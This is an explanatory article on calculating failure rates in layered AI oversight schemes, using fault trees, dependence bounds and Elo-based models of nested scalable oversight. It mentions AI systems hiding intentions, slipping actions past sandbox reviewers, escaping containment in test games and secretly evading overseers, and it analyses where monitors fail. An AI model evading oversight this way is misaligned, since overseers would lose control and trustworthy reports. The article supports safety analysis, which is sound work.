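# How failure rates combine in layered AI oversight when each layer is trained on the one below

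## What a layered oversight scheme is and what counts as its failure

A layered oversight scheme supervises an AI system through a stack of overseers, called layers. The bottom layer, layer 0, is a source the designers already trust, usually people but sometimes a written set of rules or a fixed program. Layer 0 trains layer 1, layer 1 trains or vets layer 2, and so on up to the system whose behaviour matters.

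Every layer makes some mistakes, people included. Anyone who wants to rely on such a stack needs to know how often the whole stack fails, given how often each layer does. For AI overseers, simply multiplying the layers' failure rates can give the wrong answer, because layers that learn from one another may well fail on the same cases.

### Why people stack overseers

Developers commonly steer language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model is then trained to score highly with that predictor. The method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which nobody can reliably check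 for safety or for whether it does what the user wanted. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale". One person cannot manage the security of a large computer network, for example, or take in enough of the network to judge how well an AI system manages it. Results would sometimes show eventually whether an answer was good, as economic growth might for an economic policy, but learning from feedback that takes years to arrive is very slow.

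A large volume of output makes oversight difficult even when each output is easy to judge. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that when AI agents write code and people must approve it, faster writing lengthens the approval queue until review becomes a rushed formality. It proposes that a second, independent agent review the code, and that people step in when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. The paper supports this with argument rather than measurement, but practice has moved in the same direction. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025.

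People make mistakes even when they have enough time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave participants long answers from the language model GPT-4 and let them check the answers online. The participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Layer 0 is therefore called "trusted" because of its place in the scheme, not because its error rate is zero.

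By 2026 models had taken over a good deal of routine supervision. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replaced human approval for its coding agent, Codex, with approval by a separate agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it may act freely, and needs permission to reach outside. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. A person therefore dealt with 3 requests, instead of all 720 as under the older arrangement. The ratios vary with the task and the configuration, but OpenAI's more general figure is similar, with sessions stopping for human approval roughly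 200 times less often.

Anthropic, another AI developer, uses versions of its model, Claude, to both write and review code. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* adds that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, arrange this movement as a ladder. On the lowest rung, people supply a judgement or a reference answer for every training example. On the next, a reusable model applies human criteria to many examples. On the higher rungs, the rewards, and later the tasks themselves, come from sources that need little continuing human work. RLHF spans the bottom two rungs. The ladder classifies supervision by its source and doesn't measure its reliability.

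### Five proposals with this shape

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. The next version of the model learns to reproduce the answers that the person and the copies reach together, and the person then works with copies of the improved model. The experiments used five toy problems and a hand-coded algorithm in place of the person, so they did not test whether people can split up real questions well enough.

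*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) introduced recursive reward modelling. A user trains a first agent by giving it feedback, that agent helps the user evaluate a second one, and each further agent helps evaluate its successor. To judge a novel, for instance, the user might rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. The user does a smaller share of the evaluation at every step, and Leike and colleagues left open whether an early agent's mistakes grow or disappear as later agents are trained.

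In repeated weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels examples, and a somewhat stronger model trains on those labels and then labels examples for a still stronger one. The task does not have to be divided up. Burns and colleagues tried this as one of several ways to improve on a single weak-to-strong step. In a single step, the student often became more accurate than its supervisor but remained well short of the accuracy it could reach with correct labels.

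Another proposal, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), puts a document of about ten principles near the bottom of the stack. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to these principles. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and those judgements train a preference model that supplies the reward for training the final assistant. People label answers for helpfulness but not for harmlessness.

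*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) named the general pattern nested scalable oversight. A trusted weaker model oversees an untrusted stronger one, and if that step succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. In four test games, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of every step succeeding at about one half in the best case and nearer one in ten in the others.

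### Training links and review links

These stacks have two kinds of links. A training link uses one layer's outputs as training data or reward for the layer above. A review link lets a layer inspect another system's output and reject it. A fault can pass upward through a training link. For example, if layer 1 wrongly labels a certain kind of dangerous command as safe, layer 2 may learn to treat every command of that kind as safe. A review link gives the stack a chance to stop the command before anyone runs it.

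Training links and review links combine failure rates in opposite ways. Each added training link is another place where a fault can enter, and a single bad link may be enough to spoil everything above it, although the weak-to-strong experiments suggest that a layer may also correct some of what it inherits. In a series of review links where one rejection is enough to stop an output, a bad output gets through only if every reviewer misses it. Adding a reviewer therefore cannot raise the rate at which bad outputs pass and will usually lower it, but the new reviewer might also reject good outputs by mistake.

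Most real schemes contain both connections, often between the same two parties. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of iterated amplification in which a person working with a model trains that model to imitate the pair, and the pair inspects the model whenever the training target changes. The overview's diagram uses separate arrows for training and oversight. If the pair misunderstands something, training can pass the misunderstanding to the model, and the pair inspecting the model has the same misunderstanding.

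The same verifier may not suit both training and code review for developers. For training, Trębacz and colleagues want automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. For the reviewer that developers see, they accepted missing some real bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many. An error rate from one setting therefore does not carry over to the other. In this case, the code generator and the code reviewer were also the same underlying model given different tasks, so the two roles shared an origin before any output passed between them.

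### The basic rates and probabilities

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 9,000 are good and 1,000 are bad. Reviewer A approves 100 of the bad ones, so its **miss rate**, the share of bad outputs that it approves, is 10%. It also rejects 450 of the good ones, so its **false-alarm rate**, the share of good outputs that it rejects, is 5%. Both rates differ from the share of bad outputs among those it approves, which is 100 out of 8,650, or a little over 1%. That share would rise if the system produced bad outputs more often, even if the reviewer did not change.

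A miss rate also depends on the kind of bad output. In 2026 tests by Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewing agent missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which a coding agent overstepped, for example by weakening security settings or deleting data. It missed 0.7% of synthetic attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The seven denials in the snapshot of 720 requests do not give a false-alarm rate, because the snapshot does not separate justified denials from mistaken ones.

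**Conditional probability** is the probability of one event among the cases in which another has happened. Suppose reviewer B inspects the same 1,000 bad outputs as reviewer A and also misses 100, including 40 of the 100 that A missed. B's overall miss rate is 10%, but its conditional miss rate, given that A has missed, is 40%.

**Independence** means that one layer's failure does not change the probability of another's. If A and B were independent, B would miss 10% of the bad outputs that A missed, the same as its overall miss rate, and 10 bad outputs would get past both, or 1% of the total (10% × 10%). With a conditional miss rate of 40%, 40 get past both, four times as many, even though each reviewer's own miss rate is unchanged.

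**Correlation** measures the strength of such a connection. It is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for reviewers that always miss together. When two reviewers have the same miss rate, it equals their joint miss rate minus the rate expected if they were independent, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. Here the difference is 4% − 1% = 3%. If A and B missed exactly the same outputs, it would be 10% − 1% = 9%. The correlation is therefore 3/9, or about 0.33.

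### Occasional errors and a defective layer

"This layer fails with probability 10%" can mean two things. It can be a frequency over cases, meaning that the layer approves one in ten of the bad outputs it reviews. It can also be a probability about the layer itself, meaning that there is a 10% chance its training went wrong in a way that makes it approve every bad output it reviews.

Over many outputs, the average number of misses is the same on either reading, but the risks differ greatly. Suppose an agent attempts 50 harmful actions in front of one reviewer. If the reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each action, independently of the others, at least one will almost certainly get through (1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%), but the chance that all 50 do is negligible. If instead the reviewer has a 10% chance of being defective and missing every action, and otherwise catches them all, there is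 a 10% chance that all 50 get through and a 90% chance that none do. The first reviewer is much worse when a single harmful action would be a disaster, while the second is much worse when the agent does serious damage only if it goes unnoticed for a long time.

The two probabilities also require different evidence. Anyone with a set of bad outputs can estimate how often a layer approves them by counting approvals. Counting does not directly give the probability that training went wrong, because every test runs on the same trained layer. Tests can expose a defect only if it appears in the test cases, and a developer would have to repeat the training many times to observe how often it goes wrong. Engels and colleagues instead use win rates over many games to estimate the chance that one oversight step succeeds.

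### The top event, and an example with three layers

The **top event** is the failure of the whole scheme whose probability someone wants to calculate. It needs an exact definition, including a unit. Engels and colleagues cite two American safety limits as models: fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft, and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. An oversight scheme's failure rate depends on which top event is chosen. The event might be that a given bad output comes into use, that at least one does in a year of operation, or, for a scheme built mainly from training links, that the uppermost model comes out of training with the wrong aims.

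The definition of failure also determines whether harm that bypasses the reviewers counts. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewing agent never saw 9,280 of the 10,000 actions, so its miss rate would not include any harmful action among them. Such an action would still count towards a top event defined as "the agent does something harmful". Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would not see it, or write a request that looks harmless.

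Most of the arithmetic needs only a small example, in which three reviewing layers inspect every output of one system and an output comes into use only if all three approve it. Layer 1 was trained on human labels (layer 0), layer 2 on the verdicts of layer 1, and layer 3 on the verdicts of layer 2. Each layer misses 10% of all bad outputs, a round number close to the 9.7% that OpenAI measured for its reviewer on one synthetic test set. The top event, or failure of the whole scheme, is that all three layers approve a given bad output. The three miss rates alone do not determine its probability, which also depends on how many of the bad outputs that layer 1 misses are also missed by layers 2 and 3.

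## Fault trees and the top-level failure rate

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the top event and works down to the component failures that could produce it. Engineers use fault trees when a whole system has rarely or never failed but they have failure data for its parts. A developer with several layers of oversight is often in the same position, because testing each layer on known bad outputs is much easier than waiting for enough bad outputs to slip past every layer.

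### Where the method came from

By 1971, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault-tree tools that engineers could apply to nuclear reactors, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Thomas Wellock. But after a risk calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, NASA itself relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

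The first large-scale application was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed. His team estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Commercial reactors of the same types had run for only about 200 reactor-years by then, without a core melt, so nobody could have reached that figure by counting accidents.

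Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with **event trees**, which run in the other direction. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree for each safety system gives the probability of failure at its branch. For an oversight stack, the event tree would start with a bad output and branch at layers 1, 2 and 3. The failure probability at the second branch is the probability that layer 2 misses an output that layer 1 has already missed, so an event tree requires conditional miss rates.

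The study's account of how a reactor might fail proved easier to defend than its estimates of how often one would. In 1977 the commission appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis, which praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary for ignoring their uncertainty. The commission accepted the criticism. Two months later, in 1979, a small loss of coolant and operator error destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. The study had identified both as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

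### Building a tree and adding it up

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) sets out the method. The analyst begins by stating the top event, which is the failure to be analysed. If it is too general, the analysis becomes unmanageable, and if it is too specific, the analysis covers too little of the system. For an oversight stack, "the AI causes harm" would be too general, and "layer 2 approves the deletion of one particular file" would be too specific. Vesely and colleagues recommend analysing failure rather than success, partly because people agree more easily on what counts as failure. Analysts of the Minuteman missile covered the whole system with only three fault trees, each for a different undesired event.

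The analyst then identifies what could cause the top event and connects those causes to it with gates. An **AND gate** means the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen. An **OR gate** means any one of them is enough. The analyst repeats this process for each cause and stops at failures for which data can be obtained.

In the three-layer example, the top event is that all three layers approve a given bad output, so a single AND gate joins the three misses. The opposite mistake, rejecting a good output, is a different top event and needs its own tree. In that tree, an OR gate joins the three false alarms, because one rejection is enough to stop an output.

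The next step is to find the **minimal cut sets**, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. The tree for misses has one, which contains all three misses, while the tree for false alarms has three, each containing one false alarm. Small cut sets are usually the most worrying, and when a cut set has only one member, that failure alone is enough to cause the top event.

Finally, the analyst assigns probabilities. The probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities if the members are independent. The probability of the top event is then roughly the sum of the cut sets' probabilities. This sum is slightly too high because it counts twice the cases in which two cut sets occur together, but Vesely and colleagues found it generally accurate to within 10% when the total is below 0.1.

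If the three layers are independent and each misses 10% of bad outputs, all three miss a given bad output with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If each layer also rejects 10% of good outputs, adding the rates for the other tree gives 0.3, but this approximation is accurate only when the sum is small. The exact probability that at least one layer rejects a given good output is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

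A different approval rule changes the gates and therefore both figures. If the stack decides by majority vote, a bad output gets through when any two layers miss it, which gives three cut sets of two layers each. Under independence, the probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The probability of wrongly rejecting a good output is also 0.028, by the same calculation. Compared with the unanimous rule, the majority rule rejects about a tenth as many good outputs but lets through 28 times as many bad ones.

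Multiplying failure rates makes a long stack of layers look very safe, but the result holds only if the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 0.1, the same as with a single technique.

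### Dependence acts in opposite directions at the two gates

For two layers A and B, the probabilities at the gates are:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

P(at least one fails) = P(A fails) + P(B fails) − P(both fail)

The second line subtracts the joint failure rate because adding the two layers' rates counts joint failures twice. If each layer's own failure rate stays fixed, raising the probability that both fail lowers the probability that at least one fails by the same amount. For the earlier reviewers A and B, whose joint miss rate was 4% instead of 1%, the share of bad outputs that at least one of them misses falls from 19% to 16%.

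If the layers in the three-layer example made all their mistakes on the same outputs, the stack would let through 10% of bad outputs instead of 0.1%, and would reject 10% of good outputs instead of 27.1%. A team that judged its reviewers by complaints about wrongly rejected work could therefore see complaints fall as the reviewers became more alike, while more bad outputs got through. Misses happen on bad outputs and false alarms on good ones, so layers can share one kind of mistake without sharing the other, and a team has to measure the overlap separately for each.

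With three or more layers, the overlaps between pairs of layers do not determine how many bad outputs get past every layer. Suppose that, of 1,000 bad outputs, each layer misses 100 and each pair of layers shares 40 misses. The misses are positively correlated in every pair. If the 40 shared misses are different outputs for each pair, no output gets past all three layers, fewer than the one in a thousand that independence predicts. If they are the same 40 outputs for every pair, all 40 get past.

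The AND gate's failure rate depends on layer 1's miss rate and on how often each later layer misses the bad outputs that all earlier layers missed. If layer 1 misses 10% of bad outputs, layer 2 misses 40% of those, and layer 3 misses 70% of what remains, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.028, or 28 times the 0.001 expected under independence. Multiplying the layers' ordinary miss rates underestimates the joint rate whenever these conditional rates are higher than the ordinary ones.

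Vesely and colleagues gave the same warning about nuclear systems. They wrote that if every cut set has two or more members, a calculation that assumes independence gives the lowest failure rate the design could achieve, and the true rate may be much higher. They considered such results useful for comparing designs but not as absolute figures. For AI overseers, even the comparison can be misleading. Three reviewers with the same training data and a 10% miss rate each may do worse than two with little in common and a 15% miss rate each, even though multiplying the rates gives 0.001 for the three and 0.0225 for the two.

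### Bounds that need no assumption about dependence

Sometimes a developer knows each layer's miss rate but nothing about the overlap. The **Fréchet bounds**, which take their name from the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the full range of possible results. For *n* layers with failure rates p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

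The upper bound in the first line holds because the layers cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. The lower bound holds because each layer succeeds in a share 1 − p of cases, so the share in which at least one layer succeeds cannot exceed the sum of those shares. In the remaining cases, every layer fails. For example, if three layers each miss 80% of bad outputs, they can catch at most 20% + 20% + 20% = 60% between them, so at least 40% must get past all three. In the second line, the probability that at least one layer fails is at least the failure rate of the worst layer and at most the sum of all the layers' failure rates. It equals that sum when no two layers ever fail together.

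In the three-layer example, the joint miss rate lies between 0 and 0.1, and the share of good outputs that at least one layer rejects lies between 0.1 and 0.3. If the layers fail independently, these rates are 0.001 and 0.271, which are near the favourable end of the first range and the unfavourable end of the second. The true joint miss rate could be a hundred times the independent figure, or it could be zero if the layers' weaknesses differed so much that no bad output got past all three.

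A developer who has no evidence about how much the layers' misses overlap can only be certain that the stack is as good as its best layer. Adding ten more layers with a 10% miss rate leaves the upper bound at 10%. To promise a joint miss rate below 0.1%, the developer must either find one layer that achieves this alone or measure the overlap. Even one measurement helps, because if two of the layers jointly miss 4% of bad outputs, all three together cannot miss more than 4%.

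### A tree for a stack with training links

The tree with a single AND gate shows only the review links. To include the training links, the analyst has to ask why each layer would miss a bad output, and enter any cause that affects more than one layer as a single event repeated under each of those layers.

In the example, layer 1 learned from human labels, layer 2 from layer 1, and layer 3 from layer 2. Let the top event now be that a given bad output comes into use by any route. It has two possible causes, joined by an OR gate. Either the output bypasses the reviewers (B), as actions inside a coding agent's sandbox may do, or all three layers approve it. An AND gate joins the three approvals, and under each approval an OR gate joins its possible causes:

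- F0: the human labels treat this kind of output as acceptable, and all three layers learn this.
- F1: layer 1 learns a wrong rule of its own, and layers 2 and 3 copy it.
- F2: layer 2 learns a wrong rule of its own, and layer 3 copies it.
- E1, E2 and E3: layer 1, 2 or 3 makes an isolated error that no other layer copies.

Layer 1 can fail through F0, F1 or E1. Layer 2 can fail through F0, F1, F2 or E2, and layer 3 through F0, F1, F2 or E3. Vesely and colleagues write "+" for OR and "·" for AND, which lets an analyst simplify a tree with algebra:

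Top event = B + (F0 + F1 + E1) · (F0 + F1 + F2 + E2) · (F0 + F1 + F2 + E3)

= B + F0 + F1 + F2·E1 + E1·E2·E3

The second line lists the five minimal cut sets, three of which have only one member. The diagram has three reviewers in a row, but a fault that starts lower in the stack needs fewer other failures to get past them all. A fault in the human labels defeats all three on its own, and so does a wrong rule that layer 1 passes on. A wrong rule that starts in layer 2 defeats layers 2 and 3, and the failure is complete if layer 1 also makes an isolated error.

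The table below uses invented probabilities: 0.002 for B, 0.005 each for F0 and F1, 0.01 for F2, 0.09 for E1, and 0.08 each for E2 and E3. With these figures, each layer still misses about 10% of the bad outputs it reviews.

| Minimal cut set | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Output bypasses the reviewers (B) | 0.002 | 15% |
| Fault in the human labels (F0) | 0.005 | 37% |
| Wrong rule from layer 1 (F1) | 0.005 | 37% |
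| Wrong rule from layer 2 and isolated error in layer 1 (F2, E1) | 0.0009 | 7% |
| Isolated errors in all three layers (E1, E2, E3) | 0.0006 | 4% |
| **Top event** | **0.0135** | **100%** |

Even without the bypass, the total is more than eleven times the 0.001 obtained by multiplying the three miss rates. Halving the faults in the human labels would make the top event 19% less likely. Halving layer 3's isolated errors would make it only 2% less likely, even though layer 3's miss rate would fall from about 10% to about 6%. A fourth layer, trained on the third in the same way, could remove at most the 4% share in the last row.

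This tree assumes that each layer copies every wrong rule from the layer below. The weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that a stronger student corrects some of its supervisor's errors. An analyst can allow for this with an INHIBIT gate, which lets an event take effect only if a stated condition holds. Here the condition is that training has passed the fault on. This lowers the probabilities of F0, F1 and F2, and the analyst has to estimate by how much.

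The calculation still uses multiplication, but it now assumes that the causes are independent, rather than the layers. That is more reasonable only if the tree includes every important shared cause. Vesely and colleagues therefore also suggest labeling each component with features such as its manufacturer and location, then looking for cut sets whose members all share a feature. If the three layers were copies of one base model, the last row of the table would fail this check, because their "isolated" errors might coincide. Estimating the probability of this requires a common-cause model.

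One fault tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates had more than 64 million cut sets. Analysts commonly save effort on large trees by discarding the larger cut sets. This usually does little harm when each component fails about once in a thousand times, because a cut set with three independent members then has a probability of about one in a billion. The Reactor Safety Study kept only cut sets with one or two members when it calculated independent failures, and examined larger ones only for common causes. The same shortcut would discard the only cut set in the simple three-layer tree, because that cut set has three members.

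### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment is the wider practice of tracing possible accidents and assigning probabilities to them. It works best when analysts can list the important ways a system might fail. Even for reactors, they could not be sure they had done so. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded in 1975 that it could not prove the study had considered every accident sequence, and Vesely and colleagues describe a fault tree as covering only the failures its analyst finds most credible. But the reactor analysts had a strong reason for confidence, because a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt and they knew which physical processes could melt it.

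General-purpose AI has no such bottleneck. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the classical method fits such systems poorly. Language models work in open-ended settings, the reasons for their decisions are hard to inspect, and they can fail in ways that hide the errors in their output. New capabilities may also bring kinds of failure that no one anticipated.

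One response is to search for hazards more systematically. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) provide a workbook for this in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect, rather than starting from a few familiar accident stories. They consider how the system could do harm through competence as well as incompetence, and trace paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then give each category a band of risk rather than a single exact probability, and write down their assumptions. Such a search makes gaps less likely, but it cannot show that none remain.

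Jackson and colleagues compare two other proposals. In the first, by Murray and colleagues (2025), analysts choose representative scenarios and estimate how often each begins, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm would follow. They then run the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' range of estimates, which produces a range of results. The second uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event can depend on other events. This is useful for layered oversight because the network can include layer 2's miss rate given that layer 1 has missed. However, it can require many estimates. In the worst case, the table of probabilities for an event doubles in size with every additional yes-or-no event on which it depends.

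Most current AI risk models avoid estimating correlations by assuming that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider "rarely justified". In their example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection, so the steps of an attack tend to become easier together. They also point out that the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

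Since no single model is likely to be right, workshop participants favoured building several with different assumptions. Matching results give more confidence, and differences show which assumptions matter most. For example, the two trees for the three-layer stack use the same miss rates, but their top-level failure rates differ by a factor of more than ten, entirely because one tree includes faults that pass from layer to layer. Even when models give different estimates of a risk, the same precaution may reduce it most in all of them, which is enough for many decisions.

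The numbers often have to come from expert judgement, and qualified experts are scarce. Some researchers have therefore tried using language models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. In a fault tree for AI overseers, the estimating model might underrate the faults it shares with the layers.

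The workshop participants also suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. The same is true of a fault tree, because a forgotten cause is a missing input to an OR gate, and adding it can raise the probability of the top event but never lower it. The layers and links of an oversight stack are known because somebody designed them, and tests can include failures that nobody has named. The likely omissions are faults that several layers share and routes that avoid the reviewers, which are also the events most likely to form cut sets of one. So if the other inputs are accurate, a calculated failure rate that is too high is good evidence against a stack, but an acceptably low one is much weaker evidence in its favour.

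## Chains in which every oversight step must succeed

In nested scalable oversight, one failed step ruins the result, so a fault tree would combine the step failures with an OR gate. Every extra step gives the chain another chance to fail. Extra steps can still be worthwhile because they narrow the gap between each overseer and the system it oversees. Engels and colleagues built a model to find the number of steps that best balances these two effects.

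### The game and the ratings

The model treats one step of oversight as a game between an overseer, the "Guard", and a system that tries to get past it, the "Houdini". Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use. If E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the opponent's, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer wins half its games against an equally rated opponent, one in eleven when it is 400 points behind, and ten in eleven when it is 400 points ahead.

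These ratings describe skill at one game, and each model has one rating for overseeing and another for evading. Engels and colleagues relate both to the model's general rating, which they take from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with the general rating, and levels off when the model cannot play any better. To test this, they had models write programs for a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. All three phases appeared, with some irregularities among the weaker models.

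On the rising part of the lines, four numbers determine how likely a chain is to succeed:

- m_G, the points a model gains as an overseer for each extra point of general rating.
- m_H, the points it gains as an evader.
- Δ_general, the general rating of the final system minus that of the first overseer.
- Δ_domain, the final system's rating as an evader minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer.

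In a chain of *n* steps, the intermediate models lie at equal intervals of general rating. At step *j*, the opponent's lead over its overseer is

E_H − E_G = Δ_domain − m_H·Δ_general + (j·m_H − (j − 1)·m_G)·Δ_general/n

The formula for p converts each lead into a probability, and the chain's probability of success is their product, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Engels and colleagues calculate this product for every *n* from 1 to 20 and choose the largest value. Later steps are easier than earlier ones if models improve faster at overseeing than at evading, and harder if the reverse is true.

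### A worked case

Suppose both slopes are 1, the general gap is 500 and the domain gap is 300. The opponent's lead at every step is then 500/n − 200.

| Steps | Opponent's lead | Success of each step | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.429 | 0.184 |
| 3 | −33 | 0.548 | 0.164 |
| 4 | −75 | 0.606 | 0.135 |
| 10 | −150 | 0.703 | 0.030 |

Two steps are best. Splitting the single step in two nearly triples the chance of winning each game, which more than makes up for having to win twice. With three steps, each would have to succeed with probability 0.568 to match two steps, but each succeeds with probability only 0.548. Smaller steps help less and less, because even an overseer with the same general rating as its opponent would win only 76% of the time. The chance of winning every game in a long chain is therefore close to zero.

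A single step is best when the evader has the advantage at equal general ability, or when neither side does. If both gaps are 500, for example, one step succeeds with probability 0.053 and two steps with probability 0.037. For slopes of 1, Engels and colleagues proved that one step is best both when the two gaps are equal and when the domain gap is extremely large. Their numerical results suggest the same for cases in between. A single step is also best if the first overseer has reached the flat part of its line, since a more capable successor would not oversee any better.

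At the other extreme, when evasion is very hard, each step rarely fails, so the chain's failure rate is roughly the number of steps times the failure rate of one step. The best number of steps then approaches Δ_general × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap in general rating. For a gap of 1,500 points, this gives 8.6 steps, and nine steps worked best in the numerical results.

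Counterintuitively, a larger general gap can make oversight more likely to succeed. If the domain gap in the worked case stays at 300 while the general gap doubles to 1,000, the best chain has six steps and succeeds with probability 0.76 instead of 0.184. This happens because holding the domain gap fixed raises the overseer's advantage at equal general ability from 200 points to 700. With real models, a more capable final system will often be better at evading oversight too, so a larger general gap usually makes oversight harder.

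### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among them, and models improved faster at detection than at deception as their general ratings rose. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models arguing opposite sides of a question, and stronger models judged better but did not debate more persuasively. In Backdoor Code, an overseer inspects a program for hidden malicious behaviour, and evaders started from a lower rating than overseers but improved faster. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another tries to contain it, and stronger models improved at containment but hardly at escape.

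For a general gap of 400 points, the best chain would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. At a gap of about 1,000 points, Engels and colleagues calculate success rates near zero, except in Debate, where guessing keeps the rate near 50%.

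These figures are calculated from single steps, and no model that had lost to its overseer went on to oversee a stronger one. The tests used 14 models available by April 2025, with general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap between two models was 274 points. The figures for a 400-point gap depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the tested range, and the lines may not hold for the much stronger models that have appeared since.

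A more basic difficulty is that a win rate measures how often the overseer wins, whereas calculating the chain's success requires the probability that the opponent becomes fit to oversee its successor. Beating the opponent does not make it fit, since none of the four games involves training. Before using such win rates in a real scheme, a developer would have to show that an overseer's wins predict whether the next model deserves trust.

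### Repeating the chain

A developer might run a new chain for every generation of models. Suppose a run takes place once in every interval τ, each run fails with probability p_c, and any failure means a permanent loss of control. Engels and colleagues give the probability of still having control at time *t* as

P(t) = (1 − p_c)^(t/τ)

The **half-life of control** is the time at which this probability has fallen to one half:

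t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p_c)

With one run every six months, a failure probability p_c of 10% gives a half-life of about 3.3 years, and 1% gives about 34 years. When p_c is small, running chains half as often extends the half-life about as much as halving p_c. Engels and colleagues call p_c the Compton constant, after an apocryphal story in which the physicist Arthur Compton estimated a chance of less than 3 in 100,000 that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

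The formula assumes that every run carries the same risk, whatever happened in earlier runs. If the 10% is instead the chance that the method itself is defective, the probability of keeping control drops to 90% after the first run and stays there. A record of successful runs would then be good evidence that the method works, but under the half-life formula it would not change the risk of the next run.

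### When the steps depend on each other

Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on one another in ways that could compound or attenuate errors. The product remains exact if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded. Writing S₁ for the success of the first step, S₂ for the second, and so on:

P(all succeed) = P(S₁) × P(S₂, given S₁) × … × P(Sₙ, given S₁ to Sₙ₋₁)

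In the best chain from the worked case, each of the two steps succeeds with probability 0.429. If the steps are independent, the chain succeeds with probability 0.184. If the second step succeeds 60% of the time after a successful first step, that probability rises to 0.257, and if it succeeds only 30% of the time, it falls to 0.129. Without any information about dependence, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.429. This chain is more reliable when its steps tend to succeed or fail together, even though reviewers that fail together let more bad outputs through.

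Measuring the conditional probabilities is difficult. The developer would have to test the second step using only overseers for which the first step had succeeded, but a model that had secretly evaded its overseer might look exactly like one that had not. If the test group included both, the measured rate would not be the conditional probability used in the formula.

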